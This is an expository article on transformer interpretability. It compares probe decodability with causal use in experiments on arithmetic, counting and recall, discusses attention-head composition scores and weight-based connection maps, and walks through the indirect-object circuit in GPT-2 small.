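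## Extracting a digit in another number base: quantities present but not passed on

Arithmetic makes it easier to trace specific information through a transformer, because the formula for an answer shows which intermediate results to look for. Darade and Thorat trained transformers from scratch on one arithmetic task. Probes could read the formula's intermediate results almost perfectly at one position in the prompt, but the positions that produce the answer received much simpler information from it.

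### The task and the staged algorithm

The model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from zero on the right. It has to report the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod" means taking the remainder. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the formula suggests a staged algorithm:

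1. Raise the base to the power $D$: $16^1 = 16$.
2. Divide: $255/16 = 15.9375$.
3. Round down: 15.
4. Take the remainder after dividing by 16: 15.

The last step changes nothing here, but with $D = 0$ the rounded quotient is 255 and the remainder is again 15. (In base 16, both digits of 255 are 15.)

The question is given to the model as "N 255 B 16 D 1 O", with a separate token for each digit, and the model writes the answer as two decimal digits. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the digit after "D", which I'll call the D position, is the only position before "O" where the model could have combined all three numbers. The output positions are "O", where the model predicts the first answer digit, and that first digit, where it predicts the second.

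Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks got 99.83% of the answers exactly right on pairs of $N$ and $B$ that had never occurred together in training. They had therefore learned more than a list of answers, but this test doesn't show whether they could handle numbers above 999.

### Probe scores and baselines

Linear probes found every quantity in the formula:

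| Quantity | Where the probe did best | Probe $R^2$ | $R^2$ from raw $N$, $B$, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | D position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | D position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor$ | D position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

This looks a lot like the staged algorithm, with the power first, the quotient soon after and the answer at the end. The probes also did far better than a regression on the three input numbers.

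Untrained networks with the same architecture weaken the case. Darade and Thorat measured how much of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score training had closed:

$$100 \times \frac{R^2_{\text{trained}} - R^2_{\text{untrained}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{untrained}}}$$

A rise from 0.90 to 0.94, for example, closes 40% of the gap. Training closed 98% of the gap for $B^D$ at layer 0 and 89% for the answer at layer 9. For the quotients at the D position, training never closed more than about 33%, which means that much of what the probes read there was available before training.

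The range of the quotient may be part of the reason. For $N = 999$ and $B = 16$, it is 999 when $D = 0$, 62 when $D = 1$ and 4 when $D = 2$. A probe can therefore predict most of the variation if it can recover $N$ when $D = 0$. A regression on the raw numbers can't combine the value of $N$ with whether $D$ is zero, but even random nonlinear layers could make that combination available.

### Blocking attention to the D position

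To find out when the output positions need the D position, Darade and Thorat stopped them from attending to it at selected layers and left all other attention alone. They blocked layers cumulatively, from the first layer upwards and from the last layer downwards:

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 0–9 (all) | 32.06% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
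| 4–9 | 99.75% |

With only layers 0 and 1 open, the models still answered 91% of questions correctly. With only layer 0 open, accuracy fell to 35%. Layer 1 can therefore provide most of the information needed for the outputs by reading what layer 0 left at the D position. Later layers can partly compensate when layer 1 is closed, since accuracy was still 73% with only layers 0 and 1 closed.

The 32% that remains with every layer blocked could come from guessing, because a model that knows $N$ and $B$ has only a few digits to choose from. For 255 in base 16, the possible answers are 15, 15 and 00, since the dataset also includes one position beyond the end of each number, where the answer is 00. The 32% isn't evidence that $D$ reaches the outputs some other way, because no earlier position can contain $D$ in this prompt order.

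Blocking the route shows when it matters, but not what information passes along it. The quotient was already highly decodable in early layers, so early communication could still have included it.

### Replacing what the D position sends

In the next experiment, Darade and Thorat patched the route instead of closing it. They replaced the D position's key and value vectors with those from a donor question, but only for the output positions, and left the D position's residual stream unchanged.

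When the donor had a different $D$, patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 67.63% of the time and the original answer 25.11% of the time. The results varied a lot between networks, and one network produced the donor's answer only 42.72% of the time.

They then patched every layer, using donors that differed in only one of the three numbers. The middle columns of this table apply two theories to the worked example, and the last column gives the results for all the test questions used:

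| Change in the donor | Answer if outputs use the quotient | Answer if outputs use only $D$ | Original answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$: 255 → 100 | 6 | 15 | 100.00% |
| $B$: 16 → 10 | 9 | 15 | 100.00% |
| $D$: 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00% |

(With $B = 10$, the donor's rounded quotient is 25. The outputs still have the original base, and the remainder of 25 divided by 16 is 9.)

When $D$ changed, the models gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. This mostly confirms that the patch works. The $N$ and $B$ positions come before the digit $D$ and can't depend on it, so after the patch, the outputs receive exactly what they would in the donor's own run. The results for $N$ and $B$ are the important ones. Changing either would alter the quotient, and changing $B$ would usually alter $B^D$ too, but no answers changed in either case.

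### Where the three numbers meet

The networks might still combine the numbers elsewhere in the question, so Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task. They started at the output positions and worked backwards, keeping a route if blocking it lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. The resulting circuits used about 28% of the possible connections between positions and scored 93.40% with the other candidate routes blocked. Across the three networks, the circuits contained 18 distinct connections, 17 of which appeared in all three.

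In these circuits, the digits of $N$, the last digit of $B$ and the D position each send information to the outputs. The first output position also sends information to the second. The D position receives nothing from $N$ or $B$, so it can't compute a quotient, yet the models still get most answers right.

These results rule out a theory in which the model computes $B^D$ or the quotient at the D position and the outputs depend on receiving it. The tested route carries $D$. But the output positions could still follow the staged algorithm themselves once they have all three numbers, and Darade and Thorat did not analyze the computation there. A sufficient circuit also need not be the only one. Patching would also not reveal a quotient that reaches the output positions but has no effect because those positions also have $N$ and $B$ directly.

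The training data may have favoured this arrangement. Darade and Thorat trained the networks on each question with $N$, $B$ and $D$ in all six orders. In four of those orders, $N$ or $B$ comes after $D$, so the D position can't hold the quotient. A single method that works in every order has to combine the numbers later. A model trained only on questions with $D$ last might learn to pass the quotient on.

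### Deleting what a probe finds

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar result in two-layer transformers that predict closing brackets. In a string such as "([{", the next closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one. Probes could decode the nesting depth, but deleting the directions that encoded it had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection.

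However, when Sharma and colleagues changed the attention head's queries and keys, they found that the supposedly unused directions help determine which positions the head attends to. Deleting information from the residual stream had not revealed this use.

A probe can also pick the wrong direction for a quantity that the model does use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied ordinary least-squares regression, which Darade and Thorat also used for their probes. If we describe the activations by their principal components (uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them), the weight on each direction is

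$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero. A direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.5, while one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

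Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B's predictions of the decade in which people were born. They copied the activation along the probe's direction from one person to another and checked whether the prediction moved to the second person's decade. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but using its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained to change the prediction reduced it to 6.4. So if deleting or changing a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the quantity along another direction. Darade and Thorat's patching avoids this problem because it replaces the complete key and value vectors, not just the directions their probes found.

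### Counting objects in images

Information can also affect an output even when a probe barely detects it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. The model divides an image into patches and treats each one as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches and produces the final answer.

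Huang and Chang took one image containing shapes A and B and another containing only A, and copied the activation at A's position from the first into the second. If that activation described only A, the copy should make no difference, since A is in both images. But in the middle layers, it changed the model's count from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed the count from 2 to 1. Probes recovered the count poorly from shape patches in these layers. In the final layers, probes recovered it more than 90% of the time, but copying the activation no longer changed the answer.

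The count could also be decoded from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it worked only in the last few layers. Earlier patches probably failed because later layers keep writing to CLS and replace the patched value. The problem with the late shape patches is instead that little or no computation is left to use them.

The weak probe scores in the middle layers are harder to interpret. The probe had to pick the exact count from ten options, whereas the patch only had to change the model's answer from 1 to 2. A rough signal for "more shapes" could be enough to change the answer without being precise enough for the probe to identify the count. Consistent with this, patching in images with more shapes often raised the model's count without restoring the correct total.

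There is some evidence of the same mismatch in language models. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which added vectors steered a model's output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where two lenses and a two-layer probe had all failed to decode the answer.

### Correct values behind wrong answers

When a model answers wrongly, a probe can sometimes still find the correct answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and trained probes to predict the first digit of the true sum. The probes reached over 90% accuracy in late layers, on data where the model got half the questions wrong. Even if every probe error fell on the questions the model got wrong, the probes would be right on about 80% of them.

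Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could read the digits of both input numbers almost perfectly but could not yet predict the sum well. They conclude that later layers probably contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probes learn to clean up.

Probes can also succeed by using something that happens to match the answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models how often "apple" appears in a list. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 when there were 10, but a probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99. However, the probe's 13 prompts differed only in the number of repeated words, so prompt length alone determined the count. Venkatesh attributes the error to a late MLP that overwrites the correct count. But the logit lens showed that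 Llama-3.2-1B's leading number was already wrong before that MLP; it was 12 before and 8 after.

The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler text after each, and asked for KEY1. When the model chose a wrong word, a probe found the right one 74% of the time with 256 tokens of filler and 39% with 512. Karim and colleagues compare these results with the 2% expected from guessing among about 50 candidate words. But a probe that only detected the two assigned words and guessed between them would score 50%, which the 74% result beats and the 39% result does not.

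*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used a stricter baseline. Its prompts paired eight names with eight tasks and asked for one name's task, so a probe that could detect only which tasks were in the prompt would be right 12.5% of the time. When the models answered wrongly, probes beat this baseline by an average of 19.6 percentage points across 14 models. When the list stayed the same but the question asked about a different name, the probe's answer tended to change to that name's task. This is good evidence that the probes read the pairing itself.

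Ravulapalli and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the task the probe had identified, without using the correct answer. In a related test with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 points. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected fewer errors. So the model can respond to the decoded information, although this doesn't show that it normally uses that direction.

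### A wrong choice can leave the information in the scores

It is tempting to conclude that such a model loses the correct answer somewhere between its internal state and its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why this doesn't follow. Let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the final internal state, $S$ the scores that the model computes from it, and $\hat{Z}$ the option with the highest score. Then

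$$H(Z \mid \hat{Z}) \ge H(Z \mid S) \ge H(Z \mid R)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the correct answer that remains once we know the item after the bar. This is the *data-processing inequality*: computing one thing from another can lose information about $Z$, but can't add any. Comparing a probe on $R$ with the model's choice $\hat{Z}$ covers both steps at once, so it can't show which of them lost the information.

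Their counterexample has two equally likely correct answers, 0 and 1. The state contains the correct answer, $R = Z$, and the scores are $S = (0, Z - 2)$:

| Correct answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always chooses 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the state gives the correct answer in all of those cases, but so does the second score, since −1 always means that the correct answer is 1. The scores therefore still contain the information, which is lost only when the model picks the larger score.

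This affects how to interpret Karim and colleagues' claim that information is "present but not used", because they measure use by the model's final choice. Their inequality correctly shows that the choice contains less information than the state, but the scores may still contain all of it. To show that information is lost before the scores are computed, an experimenter has to compare a decoder trained on the state with one trained on the scores.

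Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia-1.4B, using six pairs per prompt. On 193 wrong answers from the fully trained model, the decoder trained on the state was right 14.0% of the time and the one trained on the scores was right 18.1% of the time. A more sensitive comparison of their predicted probabilities also showed no clear difference. But the test is too weak to show that nothing was lost, because guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would give 16.7%.

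They also looked at six models that had to track a variable's value through Python programs. When the models gave the wrong value, probes recovered the right one far more often than chance, but the probe did not do better than the model's own scores in any of the six. The correct value was the model's second choice in 29–41% of these errors.

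## Which attention heads can pass information to each other, read from the weights

Darade and Thorat found the routes in their small networks by blocking attention and checking the answers, so their results apply to one task. The weights also limit which routes can exist, and we can check those limits without running any text through the model. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each attention head can write to only a 64-dimensional subspace of it. A later head also reads from limited subspaces. If the subspace one head writes to doesn't overlap with any that a later head reads from, the first head can't directly affect the second on any prompt.

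### Three ways for one head to affect another

We can describe a head with two matrices. $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what information it moves, and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which positions it reads from. Up to a scaling factor, a head at position $i$ gives position $j$ the attention score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$.

Suppose an earlier head has added $w_i$ to the stream at position $i$ and $w_j$ at position $j$, and call the rest of the stream $r_i$ and $r_j$. The later head's score is then

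$$(r_i + w_i)^\top W_{QK}(r_j + w_j) = r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j + w_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + w_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j$$

In $r_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j$, the earlier head has changed the label on position $j$, which Elhage and colleagues call *key composition*. In $w_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$, it has changed what position $i$ searches for, which is *query composition*. The last term needs both at once. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves that its relative strength can't exceed that of either kind alone. There is also *value composition*, in which the later head picks up what the earlier one wrote and moves it again. Each kind has its own matrix product, with 1 for the earlier head and 2 for the later one:

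| Composition | Matrix product | What the earlier head changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $(W_{QK}^{2})^\top\, W_{OV}^{1}$ | What the later head searches for |
| Key | $W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}$ | The labels it searches through |
| Value | $W_{OV}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}$ | What it moves |

Value composition makes two heads act like one. If both attend to the previous token, for example, together they move information two tokens forward.

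The best-known case of key composition is the induction head, which continues repeated phrases. Take the text "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage, and Ada", and treat each name as one token:

1. At "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and writes into the stream that this token was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head searches for a position whose previous token was "Ada".
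3. The label at "Lovelace" matches, so the head attends there.
4. Its value and output weights copy "Lovelace" to the current position, which raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token.

Step 3 works only because an earlier head changed the label. Accordingly, among the attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads appeared only in those with at least two layers. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

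### The composition score and its chance level

To measure how much of one component's output another can read, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the combined matrix by the sizes of its parts:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

$W$ is the writing component's matrix and $R$ is the reading component's matrix, such as $W_{QK}^2$ for key composition. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This *composition score* runs from 0 to 1.

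The simplest case is when each component uses a single direction, as an MLP neuron does. Let $R = a\,r^\top$ and $W = w\,b^\top$, where $r$ is the direction that one reads and $w$ the direction that the other writes. Then $RW = a\,(r^\top w)\,b^\top$, and the lengths of $a$ and $b$ cancel:

$$C = \frac{|r^\top w|}{\|r\|\,\|w\|} = |\cos\theta|$$

So $C$ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $C = 0.6$.

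Two random directions also overlap a little. In 768 dimensions, the squared cosines between a direction and the 768 axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so each squared cosine averages 1/768. The expected $C^2$ is therefore about 0.0013, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036. Wang proves that the average of $C^2$ is the same for whole heads if we rotate one of them at random.

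A head uses many directions, some more strongly than others. Wang shows that

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the reading matrix's squared strength in its direction $k$, $q_\ell$ is the same for the writing matrix and its direction $\ell$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between them. This makes the score depend heavily on how concentrated the heads are. Consider two imaginary pairs of heads with 64 directions each:

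| Pair | $C$ | Directions in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same 64 directions, all equally strong | 0.125 | 64 |
| One common direction with half of each head's squared strength, all others perpendicular | 0.5 | 1 |

The first pair could pass 64 separate numbers and the second only one, but the second scores four times as high.

When Elhage and colleagues first used the score on a two-layer model, they reported that the only substantial composition was key composition with a single previous-token head. They later discovered that a bug in their matrix library had caused it to compute a different quantity. With the corrected scores, they still found that connection, but also found that two of the induction heads rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

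### Narrow channels and shared directions

In larger models, the score was at first hard to use. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked at pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and found that these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. They then used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into parts that each read one direction and write one direction:

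$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Scoring each part separately revealed the connections. Some heads in GPT-2 small stop a later head from copying a name that has already occurred twice. In one of these heads, a single part out of 64 scored five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the top-scoring part of one such head usually weakened the suppression by 7–14%. When Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's output with a multiple of that part's output direction, the size and sign of the multiple determined whether the later head avoided the first name or the second, regardless of what the names were. One number is therefore enough to specify which name to avoid, so the channel needs only one dimension.

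Merullo and colleagues found no such standout part in the key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, so a theory of composition can't assume that heads always communicate through one or two dimensions. This channel may need more dimensions because it has to carry the identity of the previous token, which could be any of tens of thousands, but they didn't test this explanation.

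Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, take nearly the opposite approach. They object that the composition score gives too much weight to a few strong directions, and that it changes when one rewrites the weights in an equivalent form. Their alternative ignores strength altogether. Find the closest pair of directions, one from each head's set, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and continue until all 64 are used up. With $\theta_i$ as the angle between the $i$-th pair, the *projection kernel* is

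$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

This measure equals 64 for the first imaginary pair above and 1 for the second. Random sets of directions average $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, so the second pair overlaps less than chance even though it has the higher composition score.

In GPT-2 small, the composition score and the projection kernel rank all pairs of heads similarly, with correlations of 0.89 for queries, 0.84 for keys and 0.87 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from the selection itself, because a pair included for its high score on one measure will often have an unremarkable score on the other. But many pairs in the top 3% for composition score alone had small projection kernels, so the measures do disagree about the pairs that a researcher would investigate first.

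To see which measure is more useful, Yamagiwa and colleagues checked whether top-ranked pairs contained heads with known roles in the indirect-object circuit, the set of heads that completes sentences like "John gave a drink to" with the right name. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Since 36 of the 144 heads had known roles, a random ranking would score about 0.25. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265, but for values, two general-purpose similarity measures beat both. The test counts a head as a mistake if its role is in another task, so it can't show that the composition score's top-ranked pairs are meaningless.

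### A map of every pair

Wang applied the composition score to whole models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three sizes of Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters. The analysis covers heads, individual MLP neurons and the matrices that handle input and output tokens. GPT-2 small has about 630 million pairs in which one component could feed another, and Pythia-6.9B has about 130 billion.

For every pair of heads, Wang asked how far $C^2$ lies from its average under random rotation, measured in standard deviations. Averaged over queries, keys and values, 70–89% of each model's pairs were more than two standard deviations away. These are the shares above and below chance for two of the models:

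| Model | Keys | Queries | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In untrained models, only 2–3% of pairs fell on either side, so training creates this pattern. In Pythia, most of the high scores appeared within the first thousand training steps, and most of the low scores appeared later. Wang leaves open why so many pairs end up with less value composition than chance.

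The percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because two heads can be "far from chance" without being strongly connected. Random rotation barely changes the score of heads that use many directions. For two heads with 64 equally strong directions, Wang's formulas give a standard deviation of about 2% of the average $C^2$, so a pair only 4% above the average would count as far from chance. The range is wider for real heads, whose directions are less equal in strength, but the same caution applies.

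Wang therefore used a stricter test to decide which connections to draw on the map. It compares each pair of heads with others of the same kind, at the same distance in layers, and keeps only the outliers. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections passed, and many of those skip several layers. About 6% of pairs in neighbouring layers had a connection, compared with 11–14% of pairs at least seven layers apart. This pattern fits poorly with a theory in which each layer mainly passes its results to the next.

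The map also shows a connection between the induction heads and an earlier head. Wang identified five induction heads in GPT-2 small by their behaviour on repeated text. For all five, the earlier head with the highest key-composition score was head 11 in layer 4 (counting from zero), which attends to the previous token. The ranking used only the weights, so they are enough to recover this connection, but not to identify the five heads as induction heads, which Wang did from their behaviour.

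This success is consistent with the difficulties Merullo and colleagues had. The whole-matrix score can detect the connection into an induction head if that connection is spread over many directions, but when a signal is confined to one direction, the other 63 can obscure it.

Some neurons were also strongly connected. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons with a cosine of at least 0.5, while random directions would give none. On ordinary text, the activities of the two neurons in these pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

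Newer models make the calculation harder. Pythia and many others use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on how far apart the tokens are. No single $W_{QK}$ then describes a head, which Merullo and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Wang's formula omits the rotation, so the key and query results for Pythia are approximations. Many recent models also share key and value weights between heads, and Yamagiwa and colleagues say this may prevent their method from applying directly.

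### Removing what the map picks out

To test the map, Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by their connections. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, was 12.6 on the first half and 0.2 on the copy. Mean ablation of the 30 heads raised the loss on the copy to 11.8, removing 94.7% of the benefit of having seen the tokens before.

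The results for the other models are less clear-cut. The table gives the share of the benefit lost when Wang removed the group that held most of the induction heads, the same number of random heads from the same layers, or the same number of random heads from outside the group:

| Model | Heads in the group | Group | Random, same layers | Random, outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
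| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(Above 100%, the model did worse on the copy than on the original.) In the two smaller GPT-2 models, the group clearly matters far more than other heads. In GPT-Neo, removing almost any heads breaks copying, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 43% of the heads, so many that half of the heads in the same-layer control belong to it. Removing 443 heads from outside the group did almost nothing, so the group's boundary is informative, but the group is too large to really call a circuit.

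Removing parts of the group in GPT-2 small showed how much its heads back each other up:

| Heads removed | Benefit lost |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The previous-token head (layer 4, head 11) | 1.9% |
| The other 24 | 13.5% |
| The previous-token head and the other 24 | 72.9% |

The previous-token head has the highest key-composition score into every induction head, but the model copies almost as well without it. Removing it matters only when the other 24 heads are also removed. An experimenter who removed it alone might conclude that induction heads don't need a previous-token head.

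Wang's other intervention removed directions from the stream instead of removing heads. Wang added up the scores over all heads to find the ten directions that they read and write most. Wang then chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about token identity, and deleted them at every layer. Deleting these two removed 82–96% of the copying benefit in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. For Pythia, the choice of directions didn't come from the weights alone, because measuring the position information required running the model.

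But the deletion also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. The loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in Pythia. A rise of 8.1 means that the probability of the right token typically fell by a factor of more than 3,000. The deletion damaged far more than copying in Pythia, so those results don't show that the two directions are specific to induction. The evidence is stronger for GPT-2 small, where the loss rose by 1.6. Deleting the two directions in which its activations vary most raised the loss by 7.0 and removed slightly less of the copying benefit.

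### Which routes a given prompt uses

A high score means a later component can read what an earlier one writes. It doesn't show whether the earlier one writes anything useful on a particular prompt, or whether the later one attends to the position where it wrote. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head as a channel that opens only when the tokens present activate matching directions in its weights.

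Even a signal that reaches a later head may not change that head's attention. Suppose the later head gives two positions attention scores of 2 and 1, which softmax turns into shares of 73% and 27%. If an earlier head raises both scores by 5, the shares stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

Low scores are weak evidence too. Only a score of exactly zero rules out a direct connection, and even then the information could travel through an MLP or a third head. Conversely, the strong connections of head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, one of Yamagiwa and colleagues' most connected heads, may add little. The head mostly attends to its own position, where later heads can also read the same information directly from the residual stream.

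To find out which routes a prompt uses, we have to run the model on it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, do this with a single run. They record the attention shares and neuron activations and treat them as fixed, which turns the network into a graph of additive contributions. Starting from the score of the predicted token, they work backwards:

1. Divide the token's score among the components that contributed to it directly.
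2. Divide each head's share among the positions it attended to.
3. Split each position's share equally between the head's query, key and value, and divide each part among the earlier components that helped to form it.
4. Repeat until everything has been traced back to the input tokens.

MLPs work similarly, with neurons in place of positions. On 100 prompts for the indirect-object task, previous-token heads appeared among the inputs to the induction heads' keys in 98% of traces, with a median rank of 3 among attention heads after layer 0. The method also distinguished between kinds of composition. The heads that suppress the repeated name ranked first among the inputs to the name-copying heads' queries, but only tenth for their keys. This matches the circuit that earlier researchers found by path patching.

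Chen and colleagues also used the recorded activations to score how strongly each component affects later ones, and compared the scores with the damage from cutting off that component's output. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the correlation within layers was between 0.72 and 0.96, so the scores are a good guide to which components are worth testing.

They still measure contribution, which can differ from causal effect. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't show where a head would have attended if one of its inputs had been missing. Components in layer 0 also received a lot of credit on every prompt, with or without the task. Chen and colleagues discovered this by running control prompts in which no name was repeated. On these prompts, known circuit members in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while layer 0 hardly changed.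 The researchers couldn't make this check for another task, in which the model has to complete an end year later than a given start year, because they had no suitable control prompts.

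## The indirect-object circuit: tracing a route and testing the trace

Chen and colleagues checked their traces against a circuit other researchers had already worked out by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, followed a name through GPT-2 small from its place in a sentence to the model's answer. Several groups have since re-examined the circuit and the methods used to find it, so it is a good case for asking how much a traced route proves.

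The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The Redwood researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and it preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts. (Accuracy depends on the prompts and the scoring: a run in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) got 79.7%.)

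### How the name reaches the answer

One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. According to the Redwood researchers, GPT-2 small does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads:

1. At "went", two previous-token heads record that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and four induction heads attend to "went", the token after it. Both groups write information about where the first "John" was.
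3. At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring this information forward.
4. The information changes the queries of three *name movers*, which then attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

The other ten heads fit the algorithm less neatly. Two *negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident. Eight *backup name movers* mostly matter when the regular ones are missing.

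The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Their donor prompts had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. By patching the direct route from each head to the output, they found that three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the score most, which they called name movers. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To test whether the heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output weights, then through the unembedding matrix. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

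Patching routes into the name movers' queries then identified the four S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8. When these routes carried donor information, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Patching routes into the S-inhibition heads' values identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching routes into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads. One of the previous-token heads is head 11 in layer 4, which Wang's map later identified from the weights.

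### A pointer to a position

The S-inhibition heads could send the name to avoid ("John") or its position ("the second name"). To separate the two, the researchers patched these heads' outputs from sentences that changed the name, the position or both. These are the resulting scores:

| Name in the signal | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
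| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping the position made the model favour "John", but changing only the name did not. The six scores roughly fit $2.31p + 0.99n$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $n$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The route therefore mostly carries a pointer to a place in the sentence. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that a single number could control which name a later head avoids, whatever the names were.

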